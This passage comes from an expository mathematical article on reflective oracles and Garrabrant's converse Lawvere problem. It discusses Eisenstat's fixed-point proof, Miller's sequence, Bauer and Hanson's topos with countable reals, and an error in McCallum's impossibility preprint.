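3. **Composition stays computable.** Suppose g is an O-computable function from the natural numbers to the cube. For each n, the answers of O about the programs that compute g(n) are exactly the comparisons that P has to supply for the point g(n). The program from step 1 can therefore use O in place of P, so n ↦ h(g(n)) is O-computable too.
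4. **Lawvere's diagonal gives the fixed point.** Let a number n code a list of m programs, and write f_m(n) for the function into the cube whose coordinates are the functions that f assigns to those programs. Define g(n) = h(f_m(n)(n)), which is O-computable by step 3. By Theorem 1, each coordinate of g has an index, and if i codes the list of these indices, then f_m(i) = g. Setting n = i gives g(i) = h(g(i)).

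Step 1 uses thirds so that the lower and upper two-thirds overlap. By continuity, h maps every small enough box around p into one or the other, so the search succeeds. With halves, a value exactly at the midpoint could keep the program searching forever. The search can still stall when p lies on a face of the cube, because P might never confirm that a coordinate equal to 0 is at least 0. The program can skip that query, since every point of the cube satisfies the condition.

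The map h(x) = 1 − x/2 on the interval illustrates the diagonal argument. It gives g(n) = 1 − f(n)(n)/2, which a simple program computes by running τ(n) on n, then outputting 1 if the result is 0 and a fair coin toss if the result is 1. If i is the index of this program, then f(i)(i) = g(i), so g(i) = 1 − g(i)/2 and therefore g(i) = 2/3.

The binary search inside τ(i) also gives 2/3. On input i, it queries O about the program's own probability of outputting 1, at the thresholds 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and so on. These thresholds are alternately below and above 2/3, so the answers alternate between 1 and 0. The search stops in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. None of the thresholds equals 2/3, so all of these answers are determined.

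### Why the proof is circular

Eisenstat calls this proof circular because it assumes that reflective oracles exist. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they exist using Kakutani's theorem, which includes Brouwer's theorem as the case where each set F(x) is a single point. Eisenstat's proof is valid, but its assumption depends on a stronger theorem than the one it proves.

The later existence proof does not remove the circularity. Leike and colleagues present their tree search as a constructive alternative to the original proof, which uses the axiom of choice. The search succeeds only if the tree has an infinite branch, and they prove that it has one by starting from a reflective oracle, whose existence they take from the original theorem.

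Nash equilibria provide another way to construct reflective oracles. For a finite set of n queries whose programs query only one another, each at most B times, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives an oracle that is reflective on those queries. But the usual proofs that Nash equilibria exist also use Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem.

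Some ingredient of this kind is necessary because Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof, as Bauer and Hanson (2024) point out in *The Countable Reals*. In the effective topos, a mathematical universe based on computable functions, some continuous map of the square to itself moves every point by a positive distance. Lawvere's argument is constructive, so the nonconstructive part of the proof has to come from whatever supplies the surjection. Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's inside a different topos, and they too use a generalization of Kakutani's theorem to build that topos.

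Garrabrant hoped to connect the two families of fixed-point theorems, and the proof does so only in part. It uses self-reference to find a fixed point of h once a reflective oracle is available, but the oracle's existence still depends on the shape of a convex set.

### An answer "in spirit"

Eisenstat claims to answer the converse Lawvere problem only "in spirit", and says that the topological questions remain open. The natural numbers cannot map onto all functions from the natural numbers to [0,1], because there are uncountably many such functions. Theorem 1 is possible only because it is restricted to the O-computable functions. There are only countably many of these, since each is computed by a program.

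Garrabrant's question also restricts the functions, but it does so through a topology on X. No topology on the natural numbers could replace O-computability as the restriction. For each number n, the function that is 1 at n and 0 everywhere else is computable, and if it is continuous, then n is an isolated point. A topology that makes every O-computable function continuous is therefore discrete, and no discrete space solves the problem, so restating the theorem in topological terms cannot solve the original problem.

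The post also does not supply a category in which Lawvere's theorem would apply directly. It defines O-computability separately for functions on the natural numbers ℕ and functions on the cube, gives a separate proof that they compose, and repeats Lawvere's diagonal argument explicitly. Eisenstat writes that the analogy would be stronger in a cartesian closed category whose maps are the O-computable functions and in which [0,1]^ℕ is an actual function space. Eisenstat expected something like an effective topos to provide this, and left it to future work. The ordinary effective topos would not work, because a map from ℕ onto [0,1]^ℕ there would, by Lawvere's theorem, give every map from the square to itself a fixed point, which contradicts the example that Bauer and Hanson cite.

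The missing category also came up in the exchange about the term "UTM property" under *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*. The commenter asked whether the use of [0,1] was the only reason for an unrelated name. Eisenstat acknowledged that "converse Lawvere problem" is an odd name, since it suggests a problem for any category and any target Y. A small group of researchers had come to use it for the unit interval and topological spaces, and Eisenstat had departed from that usage in the post without exactly defining a new category.

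Eisenstat nevertheless finds the computability model "equally satisfying" for the study of reflective agents. He does not argue for this at length, and refers readers to Garrabrant's two posts for the motivation. In the post on the ubiquitous problem, Garrabrant had already noted that reflective oracles provide a true FairBot and may have all the benefits hoped for from the topological space, except the simplicity of avoiding computability and the continuity conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

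The computability model handles Matching Pennies better than a topological solution, whose agents could not play the game perfectly because their policies have to be continuous. In the computability model, a program playing the matching side can query O on whether its opponent shows heads with probability above 1/2, and play heads if the answer is 1. This reply is always optimal, since at exactly 1/2 both actions are equally good and either answer works. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents that choose between two actions by such a query maximize expected utility, and that when several of them play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game arises from some reflective oracle.

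The model represents agents as a list of programs, with no notion of one being close to another, so Garrabrant's continuity requirement has no counterpart here. A policy takes other programs' code as input, so it may treat two programs quite differently even if they always behave alike. This is not a problem for FairBot or for players who only need to predict one another, but the topological question would still matter for a theory of how agents respond to slightly altered opponents.

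## What happened to the question after 2017

Since Eisenstat's post, mathematicians have ruled out many candidates for the topological space X. A 2020 preprint claims that no such space exists, but its proof contains an error. Work in constructive mathematics has produced a setting in which the natural numbers map onto [0,1]^ℕ, which is close to what Eisenstat had hoped for.

### Spaces built from compact pieces

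David Simmons proved that X cannot be a locally compact Polish space. A Polish space has a countable dense subset and a topology that comes from a complete metric, and it is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood. The line, the cube and ordinary curved surfaces are examples. A later result excludes every union of countably many manifolds inside a metric space. This rules out the rational numbers, which are a countable union of points, and the real line with the natural numbers removed, which was an early proposal for X.

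All these spaces are metric and made of countably many compact pieces K_1, K_2, …, and one argument rules them all out. Suppose h is a continuous table on X × X, as in Garrabrant's second form of the question. If every point of X is isolated, Cantor's argument applies. Otherwise X contains a sequence of distinct points y_1, y_2, … that converges to some other point y.

1. For each n, there is an index i_n such that h(a, y_i) and h(a, y) differ by less than 2^(−n) for every a in K_n and every i from i_n on. Continuity gives such an index for a neighbourhood of each a, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover K_n. We can choose the indices so that i_1 < i_2 < ….
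2. Let g be 2^(−n) at the point y_(i_n), and 0 at y and at the other points of the sequence. Since 2^(−n) tends to 0, this is continuous, and Tietze's extension theorem extends it to a continuous function g from X to [0,1].
3. Any a in X belongs to some K_n. Between y and y_(i_n), row a of the table changes by less than 2^(−n), while g changes by exactly 2^(−n). So g is not row a.

In terms of agents, the policies in each compact piece share a limit on how sharply they respond to small changes, and g exceeds every piece's limit. Simmons's proof also builds a function that is too sensitive to be a row. The same idea shows that no metric space solves the problem if we replace "continuous" with "uniformly continuous" throughout. That version would suit agents that must compute their policy to a given precision with a fixed amount of work, whatever the input.

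The argument does not apply to spaces that are too large to be countable unions of compact pieces.

### McCallum's two topologies

In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) relaxed the question by giving the space of agents two topologies. The resulting spaces, A′ and A″, have the same points, but A′ has more open sets, so more functions are continuous on A′ than on A″. The policies are the continuous functions from A″ to some space B, and the map g from agents to policies only has to be continuous on A′.

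For a continuous map f from B to itself, Lawvere's argument requires the function that sends x to f(g(x)(x)) to be one of the policies. This function is continuous on A′ but might not be on A″, so McCallum adds a condition on g that ensures it is. The usual proof then gives a fixed point of f, so this generalization of Lawvere's theorem is correct.

McCallum needs specific spaces A′ and A″ to derive Brouwer's theorem from it. Their points are strings of 0s and 1s of length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. A basic open set of A″ fixes finitely many digits, and a basic open set of A′ fixes a countable initial segment. McCallum's main theorem is that a suitable surjection g exists whenever B is a closed ball.

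No such g exists, even when B is the interval [0,1]. If we take f to be the identity, the condition on g makes the diagonal function d(x) = g(x)(x) continuous on A″. Because A″ is compact, finitely many digits of x determine d(x) to within 1/4, so d cannot take both the values 0 and 1 on inputs that share these digits. Let v(x) be 0 if d never takes the value 0 on inputs that share these digits with x, and 1 otherwise. Then v differs from d at every point, and it is continuous on A″ because it depends on only finitely many digits. But g is surjective, so v = g(a) for some a, which gives v(a) = g(a)(a) = d(a), a contradiction.

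The preprint argues for a different condition on g, one that depends only on the set of values each policy takes. That condition does not make the diagonal function continuous on A″.

### The claimed proof of impossibility

McCallum's Theorem 3.1, which concerns Garrabrant's original question, states that no space A has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^A if the appropriate topology on [0,1]^A exists. In *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, the forum post that announced the preprint, McCallum claims that this answers the question negatively from the standard axioms of set theory.

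The proof relies on reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Its weakest common system, RCA₀, guarantees roughly that a set exists if a program can compute it from sets already given. A stronger system, WKL₀, adds weak Kőnig's lemma, the principle that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. McCallum supposes that A and its surjection exist, passes to a smaller copy of them, and chooses a model S of RCA₀ that contains a code for the copy but in which weak Kőnig's lemma fails. A construction from Stephen Simpson's textbook is supposed to give a continuous map of [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in S. Since Lawvere's proof is constructive, it should give a fixed point in S, which would be a contradiction.

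But S contains no such map. Shioji and Tanaka (1988) point out in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic* that RCA₀ proves that every continuous map f from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The proof repeatedly halves the interval to find where f(x) − x changes sign. If f(x) − x equals 0 at some rational number, that number is a fixed point. Otherwise f(x) − x is positive or negative at every rational number, and a program can find out which by computing f precisely enough. It then keeps the half of the interval on which the sign changes and repeats, approaching a fixed point. This fixed point is computable from f, so S contains it.

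Unlike the interval, the square does have a continuous map in S with no fixed point in S, because Shioji and Tanaka prove that the fixed-point theorem for the square is equivalent to weak Kőnig's lemma over RCA₀. For this equivalence, *Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* cites both Shioji and Tanaka and the section of Simpson's book that McCallum follows, so McCallum appears to have applied a construction for the square to the interval. Replacing the interval by the square throughout would not prove Theorem 3.1 either, because a continuous surjection from A onto [0,1]^A does not by itself give one onto the functions from A to the square, unless A also maps continuously onto A × A.

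The theorem may still be true, but this proof does not establish it. A commenter under McCallum's post corrected a side remark about computable well-orderings but did not discuss the theorem. Higuchi reports the obstruction in the October 2026 edition of the survey without reproducing the proof. None of these works settles Garrabrant's topological question.

### Miller's sequence

Bauer and Hanson built a topos in which ℕ maps onto [0,1]^ℕ. Their construction uses a sequence of real numbers that Joseph Miller constructed in 2004, whereas Eisenstat's uses a reflective oracle.

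An oracle stores a sequence a of numbers in [0,1] if it contains all the binary digits of each number. Different oracles can store the same sequence, because some numbers have two binary expansions (1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…). A real number is a-computable if a single program computes it, to any precision, from every oracle that stores a. The program may take different steps with different oracles, but it must arrive at the same number.

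Cantor's earliest proof that no sequence lists all real numbers does not meet this requirement. The proof builds a series of shrinking intervals that excludes the numbers a(n) one by one. If a(n) is more than two fifths of the way along the current interval, we keep the first fifth. If it is less than three fifths of the way along, we keep the last fifth. When a(n) lies between the two marks, either choice is correct, and a program that reads the digits may choose differently for two oracles that store the same sequence. Both resulting numbers are missing from the list, but they can differ, so the procedure need not produce an a-computable number.

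Miller proved that no cleverer procedure works for every sequence. There is a sequence μ such that, if program n computes the same number in [0,1] from every oracle that stores μ, that number is μ(n). The sequence thus lists every μ-computable number in [0,1]. Bauer and Hanson give the construction:

1. Run program n with an oracle that stores some sequence a. The program's outputs confine its result to smaller and smaller intervals, starting from [0,1]. These shrink to a single point if the program computes a number, and otherwise they may leave a wider interval.
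2. Let J_n(a) be the smallest interval that contains the results for all the oracles that store a.
3. Let F(a) be the set of sequences b with b(n) in J_n(a) for every n. This set is nonempty and convex, and the graph of F is closed.
4. A version of Kakutani's theorem for [0,1]^ℕ then gives a sequence μ that belongs to F(μ). If program n computes x from every oracle that stores μ, then J_n(μ) contains only x, so μ(n) = x.

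We can test this on a program n that reads the first binary digit of μ(n), then computes the number 0 if the digit is 1 and the number 1 if the digit is 0. If μ(n) were above 1/2, the program would compute 0 from every oracle, so μ(n) would be 0, a contradiction. Similarly, if μ(n) were below 1/2, it would have to be 1. So μ(n) = 1/2, and the program computes 0 from some oracles and 1 from others, depending on which binary expansion of 1/2 they store. A reflective oracle avoids the corresponding contradiction by answering at random.

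### A topos with countable reals

Bauer and Hanson use μ to build a topos by a method called realizability, in which a statement is true if some program supplies evidence for it. In their version, the program must work with every oracle that stores μ, though its output may vary with the oracle.

Evidence for a real number x in [0,1] is a program that computes x from every such oracle. If program n is evidence for x, then μ(n) = x by Miller's theorem. To show that μ maps ℕ onto [0,1], we need a program that, given evidence for any x, finds an m with μ(m) = x. The evidence n is already such an m, so the program returns its input.

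A similar argument gives a surjection onto [0,1]^ℕ. Evidence for a sequence v in [0,1]^ℕ is a program m that turns each n into evidence for v(n). From m and n we can write a program ℓ(m, n) that runs m on n and then computes the number that the result refers to. It computes v(n) from every oracle that stores μ, so μ(ℓ(m, n)) = v(n). The map e defined by

e(m)(n) = μ(ℓ(m, n))

therefore reaches every v in [0,1]^ℕ.

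This is the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem with A = ℕ and B = [0,1], so every map from the interval to itself in the topos has a fixed point. Every map from the cube [0,1]^k to itself also has a fixed point. A sequence of points in the cube amounts to k sequences of numbers, which we can interleave into one, so ℕ also maps onto the functions from ℕ to the cube. The same argument works for [0,1]^ℕ.

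The law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail in the topos. Every real number t in the topos is still either at least 0 or at most 0, which constructive mathematics cannot prove in general. This follows from the maps g_t, which shift the interval by t and were used in the proof that no homeomorphism exists. Each g_t has a fixed point y in the topos, and either y > 1/3 or y < 2/3. If y > 1/3, then t is at least 0, since a negative t would make 0 the only fixed point. Similarly, if y < 2/3, then t is at most 0.

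The topos has no function that makes this choice for each t or selects a fixed point of each g_t. Such a function would jump at t = 0, but Bauer and Hanson prove that no function on the real numbers of the topos has a jump. They could not determine whether all functions on these real numbers are continuous.

### The topos and Theorem 1

Bauer and Hanson do not cite Eisenstat, and *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* does not cite Miller. Even so, the two constructions correspond closely:

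| | Eisenstat's Theorem 1 | Bauer and Hanson's topos |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | a reflective oracle O, which may answer at random | the sequence μ, stored in any of several oracles |
| How a program represents a number in [0,1] | it outputs 1 with that probability | it computes the same number from every oracle that stores μ |
| Value assigned to any program | a number between P(1) and 1 − P(0) | μ(n), a number in J_n(μ) |
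| What the natural numbers list | the O-computable functions from ℕ to [0,1] | all functions from ℕ to [0,1] in the topos |
| Existence theorem behind it | Kakutani's theorem, in Ky Fan's extension | a generalization of Kakutani's theorem |

The third row shows why both lists can be complete. The fixed-point theorem assigns a value to every program, and if the program computes a number, that number is its value.

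Eisenstat's Theorem 3 also has a counterpart in the topos. For any map k from ℕ to [0,1]^ℕ in the topos, the recursion theorem again gives an m that behaves exactly like a program for k(m), whichever oracle stores μ. This m is evidence for k(m), so e(m) = k(m), and e is ubiquitous. Taking k(m)(n) = e(n)(m) gives a FairBot, as before.

The topos provides the function space that Eisenstat's post lacked, but its maps are not the O-computable functions. A program with access to O only has to produce a coin toss with the right bias, while a program in the topos has to compute the number itself to any precision. Neither work shows how to build such a topos from a reflective oracle.

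Eisenstat's proof of Brouwer's theorem covers every ordinary continuous map of the cube, because he chooses the reflective oracle to suit the map. Bauer and Hanson instead fix μ first, and their version of the theorem covers the maps that exist in the resulting topos.
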